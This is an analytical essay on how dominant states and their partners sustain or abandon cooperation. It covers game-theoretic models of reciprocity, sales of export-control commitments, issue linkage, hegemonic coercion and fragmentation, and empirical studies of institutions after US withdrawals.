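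Axelrod recognised that a reputation for bullying is more profitable than one for reciprocity. A bully defects as often as it can without making its partner give up on cooperation, and it never forgives its partner for defecting. On his payoffs, a bully facing a very patient partner could defect on almost two moves out of three and average about 4.3 points. Its partner would average barely more than the 1 point from mutual defection, but would still have no reason to revolt. Axelrod added that such a reputation is hard to acquire, because a player must first lose points in many contests with partners who fight back.

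This is a reasonable argument that a regime can last on very unequal terms, but Axelrod's players can't leave the game. If the bully's partner could get 1.5 points a move elsewhere, it would leave. A dominant state that presses its partners to the limit must therefore know what their alternatives are worth and notice when those alternatives improve.

### When the rule itself is for sale

Under reciprocity, each member of a regime complies as long as the others do, so each can help keep the rule in force by complying. A dominant state can also trade away its compliance for something unrelated to the rule, such as revenue or minerals. The United States did this when it let American firms sell some AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Other members can't prevent such a trade by complying more carefully, because the dominant state is getting something unrelated to their compliance.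 They have to guess whether someone will offer it enough. With an export control, the country most likely to make an offer is the one the control was meant to restrain, since it has the most to gain from an exemption.

The prospect of a sale lowers *w*, the weight of the future. Suppose a partner values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's and sees a chance *q* each year that the dominant state will sell the commitment, after which both sides will defect for good. Then *w* is 0.9 × (1 − *q*). Cooperation needs *w* to be at least two-thirds, so it fails once *q* exceeds about 26 per cent. At that rate, the partner would expect the commitment to last a little under four years.

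This calculation assumes the partner hears of the sale in time to stop complying. If it finds out only after complying for the year and getting nothing in return, the limit falls to about 18 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the payoffs in a real regime, but they show that a partner can have good reason to stop cooperating while it still thinks the dominant state will probably keep its promise next year.

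A sale on a known date would be worse. Axelrod explains that players who know which move will be their last have no reason to cooperate on it, because there are no later moves for it to affect. They then have no reason to cooperate on the move before, and so on back to the first. Governments are unlikely to reason this strictly, but a summit at which everybody expects a sale would give them a similar incentive to stop cooperating before the others do.

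In Axelrod's examples of partners who acted early, the other side was weak. Pompey's allies deserted him when they thought his prospects were hopeless. When a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers start to find fault with its goods and refuse to pay, because they no longer expect to need the manufacturer. Partners of a dominant state that turns transactional may lose confidence in a particular commitment for much the same reason, even though the state is not close to collapse.

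One sale can also affect partners who had no part in it. Axelrod observed that governments watch how others behave towards third parties. When Britain fought to recover the Falkland Islands, Spain could draw conclusions about Gibraltar and China about Hong Kong. Similarly, a government that sells a commitment to one buyer may lead its other partners to raise their estimates of *q*. They might be wrong, since a government may treat some commitments as negotiable and others as fixed, but it will have to persuade them of that.

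A later government that stops selling commitments won't automatically repair the damage. Axelrod proved that constant defection is stable however much players value future dealings, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. A small group can restart cooperation if its members deal with one another often enough. If each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, only about 5 per cent of their dealings need to be with each other. This is encouraging for alternative leaders in areas such as trade, where two countries can lower tariffs without waiting for the rest. It is less encouraging for export controls, which need every capable supplier to take part.

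### What linkage can add

Trading one issue for another, which political scientists call issue linkage, can also make agreements possible that would fail separately. Suppose a dominant state wants a partner to stop selling a certain machine to a rival. The dominant state would gain 30 from this and the partner would lose 20. The partner wants easier access to the dominant state's market, from which the partner would gain 25 and the dominant state would lose 10. Either agreement alone would leave one side worse off, so neither would happen. Together, they would leave the dominant state 20 better off and the partner 5 better off.

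United States senators often trade votes on unrelated bills as part of a general habit of returning favours, and Axelrod took the Senate as a typical case of cooperation. He linked this habit to the growing chance that the same members would deal with each other again. In the first forty years of the republic, about 40 per cent of the members of Congress were replaced every two years, compared with 20 per cent or less when he wrote.

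Linkage can also make an agreement easier to enforce, because a partner that cheats on one part loses the benefits of both. In the table, the partner would get 5.5 points for breaking the control on sales, a high temptation, and 4 points for breaking the agreement on market access, a low one. The other payoffs are Axelrod's. If the two are linked, a partner that cheats on both gains 3.5 points now but loses 6 on the next move, so cheating doesn't benefit it if it values the next move at least 0.58 times as much as the current one.

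| Agreement | Weight the future must have | Highest yearly chance of a sale at which cooperation holds (discount factor 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Control on sales alone | 0.83 | 7% |
| Market access alone | 0.33 | 63% |
| The two linked | 0.58 | 35% |

If the yearly chance of a sale is between 7 and 35 per cent, linkage preserves a control that would have failed by itself. Between 35 and 63 per cent, it ends an agreement on market access that would otherwise have survived. Linkage also exposes each half of the package to the sale of the other. If the dominant state has a 20 per cent chance of selling each half in a given year, and the loss of one ends the other, the package has a 36 per cent chance of ending that year. That is above the 35 per cent threshold, so the partners would have done better to keep the two issues apart.

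The effect of linkage on a rule therefore depends a good deal on whether it rewards compliance or sells exceptions. The White House's offer of better commercial treatment rewards countries that align their export controls with America's. This should widen the range of possible agreements, provided the partners expect the reward to continue. When the dominant state sells a licence to the target of a control, it is selling an exception. The buyer and seller may both gain, but the other members lose some of the protection they were complying for and get no share of the price.

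When Washington used tariff threats to obtain concessions on immigration, it put its trade commitments in doubt. That can be worthwhile if the threat ends once the partner has met the demand. But if the partner expects a new demand the following year, each concession gives it less security.

Linkage should do more good than harm when the parties agree on a package with fixed terms, when everyone who gives something up shares in the gains, and when the dominant state would lose a lot by reopening the deal. A government that regards every deal as provisional will find such packages hard to offer. It can still make exchanges in which both sides deliver at once, since neither has to trust the other. But most of what an export control or inspection regime provides comes from compliance over many years. As *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out, when the two sides deliver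 at different times, the one that goes first has to trust the other or risk being exploited.

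## What does a dominant state lose when it stops limiting its own demands?

A country that relies on a dominant state's currency, market or technology lets its own industry shrink, or never builds one, before it knows what the dominant state will demand for access. If it expects heavy demands, it can keep its own alternative, even a poor one. A dominant state that demands all it can may therefore gain more now but have fewer countries depending on it later. Economists have recently modelled when this happens.

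### Preparing for a demand before it comes

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes a world with one hegemon and many other countries. Its main application is financial services such as payment systems, which work better when more banks use them. A bank can buy these services from the hegemon, from a supplier in its own country, or from both.

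Every government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own banks, and it can't change them later. The hegemon then makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it demand to pay money or change which services it buys. A bank that refuses loses access to the hegemon's services. Production and trade then take place. Only the hegemon can make demands after the other governments have fixed their policies.

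Let *V* be what a bank earns with access, *T* the cost to the bank of meeting the hegemon's demands, and *V*° what the bank would earn without access. The bank accepts the demands in return for access if *V* − *T* is at least as large as *V*°, a condition economists call the participation constraint. The hegemon demands as much as this constraint allows, so the bank ends up with *V*°, the same as if it had refused.

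The hegemon can raise *T* further by widening the gap between *V* and *V*°. It might improve its own service, or require banks to use the domestic service less so that it stays small and inefficient. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon will push other countries to depend on its network more than is best for the world as a whole.

The other governments foresee this when they set their policies. Since their banks will end up with *V*° in any case, they try to raise *V*°. The domestic service improves as more banks use it, so any use of the hegemon's network keeps the domestic service from improving as much as it could. In the simplest version of the model, each government therefore subsidises the domestic service and bans the foreign one. The hegemon then has nobody to threaten and collects nothing, while the other countries are worse off than if no state had been able to coerce them.

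Banks wouldn't do this by themselves. A European bank that gives in to an American demand considers its own business and ignores what happens when hundreds of banks do the same, which is why governments step in. But each government ignores the harm its exit does to countries still using the network. Each exit makes the network less useful to those countries and gives them more reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

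They describe complete fragmentation as an extreme result. In their general model, countries only tend to move away from what the hegemon controls. If a government's policies can't affect prices or productivity, its best policy is to do nothing, because it can't improve its outside option. The prediction is therefore strongest for industries in which size matters a great deal, such as payments and information technology, and much weaker for a country with no industry it could build up.

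### What a cap is worth

Clayton and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 5, that a hegemon and its partners both do better if the hegemon commits in advance to taking only a small, fixed share of what the partners earn with access to its network. The partners then use the network as much as they would if nobody could coerce them, and the hegemon collects a modest amount instead of nothing. The commitment needs to bind only the hegemon. This result gives a formal basis to Ikenberry's argument about self-restraint, and Clayton and colleagues suggest it as a reason why a dominant state might set up bodies like the World Trade Organization.

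In a simplified example with invented numbers, an ally earns 100 a year inside the hegemon's network. It would earn 60 if it lost access without an alternative, or 75 if it had already left and built one. A hegemon that takes everything it can will take 40 from an ally with no alternative, leaving it with 60. The ally expects this, so it leaves and builds an alternative, and the hegemon gets nothing. But if the ally trusts the hegemon to take only 15, it stays and keeps 85. It would accept any charge up to 25.

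That limit applies to the hegemon's combined demands. Suppose complying with the hegemon's export controls already costs the ally 12 a year in sales. If the hegemon then imposes a tariff that costs the ally another 15, the total is 27, and the ally does better outside the network, though it would have accepted either demand alone. A government that raises tariffs on its allies therefore reduces the net benefit that gives them a reason to enforce its export controls.

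Clayton and colleagues assume that the hegemon can bind itself. If it can only promise to keep the cap, it will be tempted to break it once the ally has given up its own industry. Breaking the cap yields 40 once and then nothing, because the ally leaves for good. Keeping it yields 15 every year. If *w* is the weight of next year relative to this one, as in Axelrod's game, keeping the cap is worth 15/(1 − *w*), which reaches 40 only if *w* is at least 0.625.

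A lower cap makes the hegemon's promise to the ally harder to believe. If the hegemon takes only 5 a year, it has little to lose by breaking the cap, and *w* would have to be at least 0.875. At 25 a year, 0.375 would be enough. This is an argument for burden-sharing, since an ally that pays more gives the hegemon more reason to keep its word. However, a cap of 25 leaves no room for error. If the ally's alternative turns out to be worth 80 instead of 75, the ally will leave, whereas it would stay under a cap of 15.

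The example also assumes that the ally can replace the hegemon's services within a year. If replacement takes longer, the hegemon can take 40 every year until it is ready, so the cap holds only if *w*, raised to the power of the number of years needed, is at least 0.625. The ally also has more at stake. If it gave up a working industry to earn an extra 10 a year inside the network and the hegemon then broke the cap, the ally would be 15 a year worse off than if it had kept the industry, until it could rebuild.

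| Years the ally needs to replace the hegemon's input | Lowest weight on next year at which the hegemon keeps its cap | Highest yearly chance of a breach at which the ally gives up its industry (*w* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9% |

A hegemon that values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's would keep its limit on what it demands for an input that allies need three years to replace, but break it for one that takes ten. Its promises are therefore least believable for the inputs that give it the most power. An ally that still makes such an input will want to keep making it, even at a loss, while one that never made it can start now but will be exposed to the hegemon's demands for years.

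Evidence that pressure leads to substitutes comes mainly from rivals. *Discussion*, Pflueger's (2026) commentary on a study of economic pressure, reported that Chinese firms spend more on research when export controls target them. This is consistent with the model, but these firms were reacting to controls already in force, and more spending doesn't mean they will succeed. The finding is of little use in predicting whether an ally will pay for an alternative before anyone has threatened it.

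### Why 95 per cent is worth so much more than 85

A hegemon may lose most of its leverage long before its partners leave. Clayton and colleagues show that a state's power rises increasingly fast as its control of an input approaches 100 per cent, so it has much more power with 95 per cent than with 85 per cent. A target cut off by a hegemon that controls 95 per cent can fall back on only 5 per cent of its usual supply, but it has three times as much if the hegemon controls 85 per cent.

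In their formula, a cut-off multiplies the effective price of a country's foreign supplies by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power 1/(σ − 1), where *s* is the share the hegemon controls and σ measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. They set σ at 1.78 for finance, where switching is hard, and at 6 for goods and other services. A hegemon that controls 95 per cent of finance could multiply the price by about 47, compared with 11 at 85 per cent. For goods, the same shares give multiples of only 1.8 and 1.5.

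The damage to the whole economy would be far smaller than these multiples suggest, because countries also have domestic banks and spend only a small part of their money on finance. The value of σ for finance is uncertain, and the shares date from 2019, but the shape of the curve doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

Clayton and colleagues conclude that a small or medium-sized country can withstand much of the pressure once another provider has 10 per cent of the market. Using that provider does not simply replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, because a supplier with 10 per cent of the market has little power of its own. Allies can therefore become a good deal more secure by diversifying modestly, while still doing most of their business with the United States. That would be good for the world economy, but Washington would see little sign in trade statistics that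 its threats had lost much of their force.

Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official writing in Foreign Affairs, makes a similar point about chokepoints, inputs so concentrated that whoever controls them can coerce those who need them. He argues that a state needs a near-monopoly, not just the largest market share. The dollar comes close to one in foreign-exchange trading, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Fishman thinks American tariffs give Washington less leverage because the United States has no comparable hold over world demand.

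Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its partners, including the euro area, Britain and Japan, together often control more than 80 or 90 per cent of the foreign financial services that a country buys. The United States alone controls considerably less. To shut a country out of international payments, for example, it needs the help of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that runs the bank messaging network.

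The estimates for the coalition assume that its members will join in a threat. But Washington has to persuade them, and it is now also asking them for more money and trade concessions. If European providers refused to join a cut-off, the target would keep a usable alternative, and the American threat would lose much more force than one would expect from Europe's market share alone. Restraint towards allies therefore helps give the United States power over its rivals, and a government that weighs the gains from each alliance separately may easily overlook this.

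### Leaders who expect to become followers

Clayton and colleagues leave largely open why a dominant state would give up self-restraint if it benefits from it. They suggest that the American and Chinese governments have become less committed to the old rules, and leave the conditions under which a hegemon turns extractive for future research.

Carvalho and colleagues model trade as a system in which the largest economy decides in each period whether countries trade under common rules or bargain according to their power. Which economy is largest changes over time. They use "hegemon" more narrowly than most writers do, for a leader so far ahead that smaller countries would refuse to deal with it without rules. A hegemon therefore prefers rules. A leader with a smaller advantage, which they call "dominant", gains more from bargaining, because smaller countries will negotiate with it even without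 rules.

Carvalho and colleagues argue that the United States has become more demanding because it is relatively weaker. By their figures, its share of world output was above 45 per cent just after the Second World War and has since fallen far. Their explanation depends on an assumption about what leading states of different sizes prefer in the short run. They support the assumption with earlier research but don't derive it, and it may not hold outside trade.

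A merely dominant leader may still keep rules it has inherited, because it might one day be a follower and want their protection. In the paper's numerical example, two countries each get 1 per period under rules. When they bargain by power, the leader gets 1.1 and the follower 0.8. This simplified version leaves out periods with a true hegemon, so nobody ever restores the rules once a leader has broken them. A leader that values the next period at 0.9 times the current one will then keep the rules only if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance per period of losing its lead. If it values the next period at 0.7 times the current one, the chance must be at least 43 per cent.

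In this model, therefore, lasting dominance makes rules harder to sustain, which is nearly the reverse of hegemonic stability theory. When Carvalho and colleagues raised the chance that a dominant leader keeps its position from 10 to 99 per cent per period, permanent rules became almost impossible to sustain, however patient the leader. An American government confident of staying ahead of China would have little reason to protect itself with rules, while one that expected China to overtake the United States should want to preserve rules that would later bind Beijing. The White House's complaints about the present order suggest that it places little value on this protection.

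Rules can be permanent only if creating them is neither too hard nor too easy. If it is too hard, nobody creates them. If it is very easy, a dominant leader can break the rules knowing that a later hegemon will easily restore them, so the world alternates between the two systems. After a breakdown, only a hegemon in the narrow sense will take on the work of restoring the rules. Neither the United States nor China may now be far enough ahead to qualify, so a leader that broke the rules by mistake might be unable to restore them.

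Carvalho and colleagues also consider a world with two leaders. Each can gain by exploiting its market power while the other follows the rules, and if one leader can sustain the rules alone, the other is tempted to let it do so. The rules can still last, but this is less likely when the temptation to exploit market power is strong.

One remedy they discuss is "optimal appeasement", giving the leader just enough extra benefit to make it keep the system. This is a respectable theoretical case for repricing, and it resembles Miran's proposals for sharing the cost of American protection. It works only if the leader accepts the better terms as final, because a further demand would put the system at risk again. Alternatively, the other members could continue without the leader. They would have less to fear from its market power but would gain less from trade.

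When a strong state drops its restraint, Clayton and colleagues expect its partners to build alternatives, while Carvalho and colleagues expect the partners of a merely dominant state to keep negotiating. Either could be right, depending on what an alternative is worth. In the example above, the ally left because its alternative was worth 75. If that alternative had been worth only 55, it would have done better to stay and keep 60, and the hegemon could have taken 40 every year without losing the ally. Whether hard bargaining destroys a regime may therefore depend less on how much it angers the members than on what they can build.

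### Partners who can retaliate or need protection

Followers in Clayton and colleagues' basic model are all alike, and none of them can threaten the hegemon in return. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, the political scientists who developed the idea of "weaponized interdependence", describe a world in which some states can. Their 2019 argument, as Norrlof (2025) summarises it, is that a state that controls a central point in a financial or information network can coerce or monitor its rivals. Farrell and Newman write in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) that the United States did this for more than two decades and now faces other powers with chokepoints of their own. Foreign Affairs, introducing a podcast on their essay, names China as the first of these powers.

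A partner with its own chokepoint can retaliate as well as accept or refuse an offer. If it can impose a loss of 30 on the hegemon by withholding an important material or machine, a demand worth 40 is no longer very attractive. Such a partner may not need the hegemon to promise restraint, because it can punish excessive demands. Partners without a chokepoint still need that promise, so a regime may hold together for a few members while the rest look for ways to leave.

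According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a conference it held, Giovanni Violante raised the same problem when he asked whether the results would hold with several hegemons. A rival hegemon might offer followers a better alternative, which would force the first to ask for less. It might also make its own threats and push followers to choose a side. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that this case still needs study. At the same conference, John Leahy asked why the model concentrated on the target when the hegemon's capacity and willingness to use its power might matter as much.

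Alliances are largely missing from the theory as well. In their general model, Clayton and colleagues allow a hegemon to have security goals, such as wanting a rival to do less military research. But the hegemon threatens only to withhold economic inputs, and no country depends on it for defence. For an ally with a hostile neighbour, losing American protection might reduce the payoff from leaving unprepared to 20, and the payoff from leaving with its own alternative to 30. The hegemon could then take up to 70 before the ally preferred to leave. This may be one reason allies give up much more than one would expect from a model of payment systems.

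In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show how a hegemon can combine such threats into joint threats, a form of issue linkage in which a partner that breaks one agreement loses several relationships at once. A hegemon can use joint threats to enforce agreements and also to influence its partners' dealings with others, as when Washington pressed European firms to stop buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In the model, each buyer that gives up the equipment makes it less useful to the rest, so the pressure also reduces its use in countries that Washington can't influence directly. Many of the demands on members of an export-control regime also concern their dealings with others. Partners bear the cost of these demands as well as of any payments they make to the hegemon, but a cap on payments alone would not limit the demands.

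The political scientist Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, responded to *Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2025), a survey by the same authors, with objections that also apply to their other models. He argued that outsiders can't tell how much a government values its geopolitical goals, because its words and actions are part of its bargaining strategy. An ally therefore has difficulty judging whether a demand is the hegemon's real aim or an opening bid. The hegemon also has to set the cap on its demands without knowing exactly what the ally's alternative is worth.

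Frieden's main complaint is about domestic politics. Export controls shut a country's own firms out of profitable markets, and its consumers pay for its tariffs. The goods that a target needs most may also be the most profitable for the hegemon's exporters, who will then lobby against withholding them. A threat is credible only if the government can withstand that pressure. In the worked example, the hegemon is a single decision-maker that weighs 40 now against 15 a year. In an actual government, the officials who collect the 40 may leave office before the annual loss of 15 falls on their successors.

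Domestic politics could also speed up a network's decline. Frieden explains that as a network grows, the firms that profit from it become richer and more influential, and they press their governments to stay in it. When it shrinks, those firms lose influence, and the process reverses in an "ever-faster downward spiral". He does not estimate how far a network must shrink before the spiral starts. Exporters and banks that still depend on the American market may therefore keep their governments in American-led regimes for some time after those governments have begun to pay for alternatives.

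## How often have institutions survived the withdrawal of American support?

The United States has often withdrawn from international institutions since 1945. *After Exit*, a conference paper by Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), examined 115 of these withdrawals up to 2020 and found that about 65 per cent of the institutions held up, far more than Kindleberger's theory would predict. But when he repeated the study in 2025 with more cases and a different measure, the figure fell to 35 per cent.

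### 115 withdrawals

Heinkelmann-Wild included organisations and agreements that had at least three member states. He called a withdrawal "hard" if the United States gave up its membership, as it did in UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984. He called it "soft" if the United States remained a member but stopped all its payments, or if it failed to ratify an agreement it had signed, such as the nuclear test-ban treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. Unratified agreements are an imperfect test of what happens when a sponsor leaves, because the other signatories never had full American participation to lose.

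He compared each institution in the ten years before and after the withdrawal. To count as resilient, it had to keep its members or its rate of ratification, and meet as regularly as before. The remaining states also had to show commitment, either by filling the budget gap or by not rejecting the rules in public. If any of these declined, he recorded the institution as decaying, unless the remaining members had closed it and set up an equivalent. These tests measure membership well but compliance only partly, since a government can pay its dues and praise a treaty while breaking it. They hardly measure whether the institution achieved anything.

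By this measure 75 institutions were resilient and 40 decayed. Of the 50 organisations, 40 (80 per cent) were resilient, compared with 36 of the 65 agreements (55 per cent). The resilient cases in the two groups add up to 76, not 75, and so do his figures for withdrawals during and after the Cold War. He seems to have miscounted one case, which barely changes the percentages. The short follow-up for recent cases matters more, because for withdrawals after 2009 he used whatever years were available, which for the Paris climate agreement meant about three.

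### Strong institutions and capable members

Heinkelmann-Wild used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the chance of an outcome when the others stay the same. A one-unit rise on his index of institutional strength increased the chance of resilience by 38 percentage points. The index covers precise and binding rules, a large independent secretariat, and powers to monitor, settle disputes and enforce. Institutions concerned with human rights were 28 points more likely to be resilient, which he attributed to their legitimacy. The chance was 29 points lower where the United States was indispensable to the task or tried to undermine the institution from outside.

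Each further capable member added only 2.5 points, but going from none to about thirty added 62. He defined capable members as states that had large military, economic and human resources and did not depend heavily on trade with the United States. For the years after 2008 he instead counted G20 members, including Canada and Mexico, which do depend heavily on that trade. The result broadly supports Snidal's argument that several states can replace a hegemon. It shows no sign of the free riding one might expect as the group grows, although this kind of model would probably not detect it.

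The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. With ten variables and only 40 cases of decay, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95 per cent range for institutional strength runs from a 1.6-fold increase in the odds of resilience to a 150-fold increase, approximately. The effect of capable members was no longer statistically significant when Heinkelmann-Wild used their share of the membership instead of their number, and the effect of institutional strength also lost significance with each simpler measure of it.

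Hindsight may also have biased the judgement that the United States was indispensable. He judged each case from newspapers, think-tank reports and academic work, and writers are more likely to call America indispensable to an institution that went on to fail. He also tried American GDP as a substitute measure and found no significant effect, which is not surprising because the size of an economy is a poor guide to who controls a particular weapon or machine.

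Subject to those cautions, the estimates give a rough idea of the prospects for an informal arrangement such as an export-control group. The table applies the coefficients from his model without control variables to an institution that scores zero for institutional strength and does not deal with human rights.

| Capable members remaining | Chance of resilience if the United States is dispensable | Chance if it is indispensable or obstructs |
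|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 9% |
| 10 | 54% | 15% |
| 20 | 78% | 34% |

A small group that relies on technology only Americans can supply would be in the top right-hand cell. No export-control group is likely to fit the model exactly, but the gap between the columns would matter even if the true effect were half as large.

### The same question with a different measure

*Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen*, the later study by Heinkelmann-Wild, extended the data to 2024 and counted 166 withdrawals. Nineteen came in Trump's first term, compared with 20 each in Bill Clinton's second term and George W. Bush's first. The Clinton figure was high because Republicans controlled Congress.

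He had enough information to follow 130 institutions, of which 46 (35 per cent) were resilient, 67 (52 per cent) declined and 17 (13 per cent) failed completely. This time he compared the year before the withdrawal with up to ten years after it. He dropped the count of meetings and looked at participation, the share of compulsory dues that an organisation's members paid, and the share of signatories that ratified an agreement within four years.

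The newer sample contains many more agreements, which did worse than organisations in the earlier study, but this explains little of the change. If its 29 organisations and 101 agreements had survived at the earlier rates, about 61 per cent would have been resilient. Most of the fall must therefore come from the new measure or the added cases. The newer measure may be too harsh, since it counts a modest drop in dues as decline. The older one was probably too lenient, since holding meetings requires very little of governments. The abstract of Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset*, a working paper on the same data, still stressed the overall resilience of the multilateral order. That is fair if resilience means avoiding complete failure, but not if it means keeping the other members' support.

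Neither count includes institutions that the United States did not leave. Some of the institutions that declined after it left would have declined anyway, but there is no way to tell how many without a comparison group.

### Organisations that are hard to kill

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tracks 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, including ones that no member had left, which gives it a comparison group. It counts an organisation as dead if it fell below three member states, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, but not if it merged or was replaced. By this definition, 136 died.

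One study found no clear link between the departure of an ordinary member and the death of an organisation, but when a founding member left, the risk of death in the following year was about five times as high. Some of these departures were symptoms of existing trouble, as when members left the Warsaw Pact at the end of the Cold War.

They also found that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful state left. This estimate rests on very little evidence, though it looks overwhelming. Their main model relates deaths to withdrawals announced the year before, and fewer than 1 per cent of organisations die each year. About 100 withdrawals by powerful states would therefore be followed by less than one death by chance, and there was none. They report mostly similar results over longer periods. Even so, the finding is better evidence that such departures are seldom fatal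 than that they help organisations survive.

The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and later rejoined six. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, none of the 12 shut down, although they also describe the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which shut down in 1990 after tin prices collapsed. The United States is often both a founder and a powerful member, but they estimated the effects of losing each kind of member in separate models, so their results don't show which effect would prevail.

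Survival in this sense is a low bar, since one full meeting every ten years meets part of it. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), whose work von Borzyskowski and Vabulas built on, found that more than a third of international organisations have died, and that many of these were succeeded by another. Small and young organisations were the most likely to die. Julia Gray (2018) showed that many others live on as "zombies" after they have stopped delivering much to their members, a decline that a count of deaths misses.

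The effects of the American withdrawal may have taken more than a decade to appear at the UN Industrial Development Organization. When the United States left in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that Britain left in 2012 and eight more countries, including France, Belgium and Denmark, followed by 2017. These departures may have had little to do with the American one, but a study with a ten-year window would miss them either way and could reasonably call the organisation's response a success.

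China meanwhile raised its contributions and gained influence. In *Multilateralism without the United States*, a June 2025 interview with Louis, Heinkelmann-Wild said that China had used the organisation to give its Belt and Road investment programme the appearance of UN approval, until a new German head resisted. The organisation survived, but for some years it served a purpose its Western founders had not intended.

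### Who steps in

Heinkelmann-Wild explains these differences with what he calls leadership transition theory. In this theory, an institution loses money and enforcement when a hegemon leaves, and it also loses legitimacy because its most powerful member has declared it not worth supporting. To make up for these losses, an alternative leader must be credible enough to persuade other members that the institution is still worthwhile, and must gather enough resources from them to do the work. The leader can be a state, a group of states or the institution's own officials. *After Exit*, his unpublished book with the same title as the conference paper, tests the theory with four case studies and more than 60 interviews.

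After President Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the remaining eleven members had the resources to continue but could not use the original treaty. It required ratification by states with 85 per cent of the signatories' combined GDP, which was impossible without the United States. The eleven agreed a successor with a lower threshold and suspended 22 provisions, many of them intellectual property rules that American negotiators had wanted. Britain joined in 2024. But the successor was worth less to its members than the original because it did not give them preferential access to the American market, the largest in the original deal.

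After the United States announced its first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, the European Union defended the agreement, raised its own target for cutting emissions and worked with China, the largest emitter. According to Heinkelmann-Wild, it also used its economic power to keep Brazil in when President Jair Bolsonaro threatened to leave. No other major emitter withdrew, and several set higher targets. Heinkelmann-Wild, in *United Without the US*, compares this with the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty that the United States abandoned in 2001, to see how much the remaining states' resources mattered. Kyoto had set no limits on China's emissions, so its European supporters had far fewer resources to draw on.

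The Paris Agreement is good evidence that other states will keep a regime's membership and procedures going. It is weaker evidence that they will cut emissions, because a higher target is only a promise. The first American absence was also short. President Biden rejoined in 2021, and governments that expected this had good reason to wait. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, and governments may be less confident that the United States will return again.

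When the UN Population Fund lost its American funding in 2017, its officials raised more from other members, helped by a good reputation and support from civil society groups. The UN Relief and Works Agency, which runs schools and clinics for Palestinian refugees, did much worse when the United States stopped its payments in 2018. Its officials also tried to replace the money, but the agency's management had a poor reputation and its work was politically contested. Some other governments cut their own contributions. In Heinkelmann-Wild's account, the agency could barely continue its services.

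Heinkelmann-Wild treats this pair as a test of credibility. Another explanation appears in his 2021 paper. The Trump administration also pressed the remaining donors to abandon the refugee agency, so the agency may have failed to replace the money because Washington was working against it, as Washington also did with the Iran nuclear deal. If so, even an agency with a good reputation might have failed.

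### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump began his second term by ordering the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement. In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 more international bodies. The change is smaller than that number suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list, including bodies for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Some entries, such as the UN University, which published their brief, don't have states as members. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that about two-thirds of the 66 were not on a list of organisations the United States funded in 2023, though some may have received American money through a parent body.

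A few of the departures are serious. IDDRI, a French research institute, put the American share of the World Health Organization's budget at 20 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and estimated a possible shortfall of about 22 per cent for the UN climate convention and its scientific panel. Argentina followed the United States out of the health organisation. The other members still agreed a pandemic treaty, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest they might not have done so if the United States had taken part. That is plausible, but a treaty without the largest donor also covers less of the world and has less funding.

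Some of these exits may not last. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that about half of states that leave an organisation return to it. The United States is due to leave UNESCO for the third time on 31 December 2026. It rejoined in 2003 and again in 2023, partly to keep China from gaining influence over global standards in its absence. A ten-year assessment of the latest withdrawals will not be possible until the mid-2030s.

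Alternative leaders also face a harder task than they did in 2017. In his interview with Louis, Heinkelmann-Wild still thought Europe was the best candidate, because other governments trust it more than they trust China to look after shared institutions. But he acknowledged that the Russian threat had made European governments more dependent on American protection, and that higher defence spending might take money from development aid. He also thought so many rapid American withdrawals could leave Europeans quarrelling over which institution to save first. His regression treats each case as separate, so it can't show what happens when the same few countries have to rescue many institutions at once.

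Formal withdrawals also account for a small part of the money at stake. IDDRI calculated that those announced between January 2025 and January 2026 represented about 4 per cent of what the United States had paid to international organisations in 2023. Meanwhile, the total budget for such payments had fallen sharply, and IDDRI expected that it might fall to a quarter of its 2024 level in 2026. Heinkelmann-Wild counted a loss of funding only when the United States stopped paying altogether, so his data would not include an institution that lost most but not all of its American money.

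### Where the United States leaves and where it bargains

States often threaten to withdraw as a bargaining move, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that about 90 per cent of these threats are never carried out. Most departures therefore occur when a state could not get what it wanted or did not want to stay on any terms. A count of exits omits the institutions that kept their leading member by making concessions, whether those concessions strengthened or gradually weakened them.

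The United States also chooses which institutions to leave. Heinkelmann-Wild found that it had withdrawn, at least temporarily, from 24 per cent of the organisations that decide by majority vote, 15 per cent of those with weighted votes and 13 per cent of those that require unanimity. The differences are modest and each group contains few organisations, but withdrawals from agreements show a similar pattern. In Trump's first term, the United States left the UN Human Rights Council, where it could not stop majorities from condemning Israel. It kept its seat on the Security Council, where it has a veto, and stayed in the World Bank, which offered it concessions.

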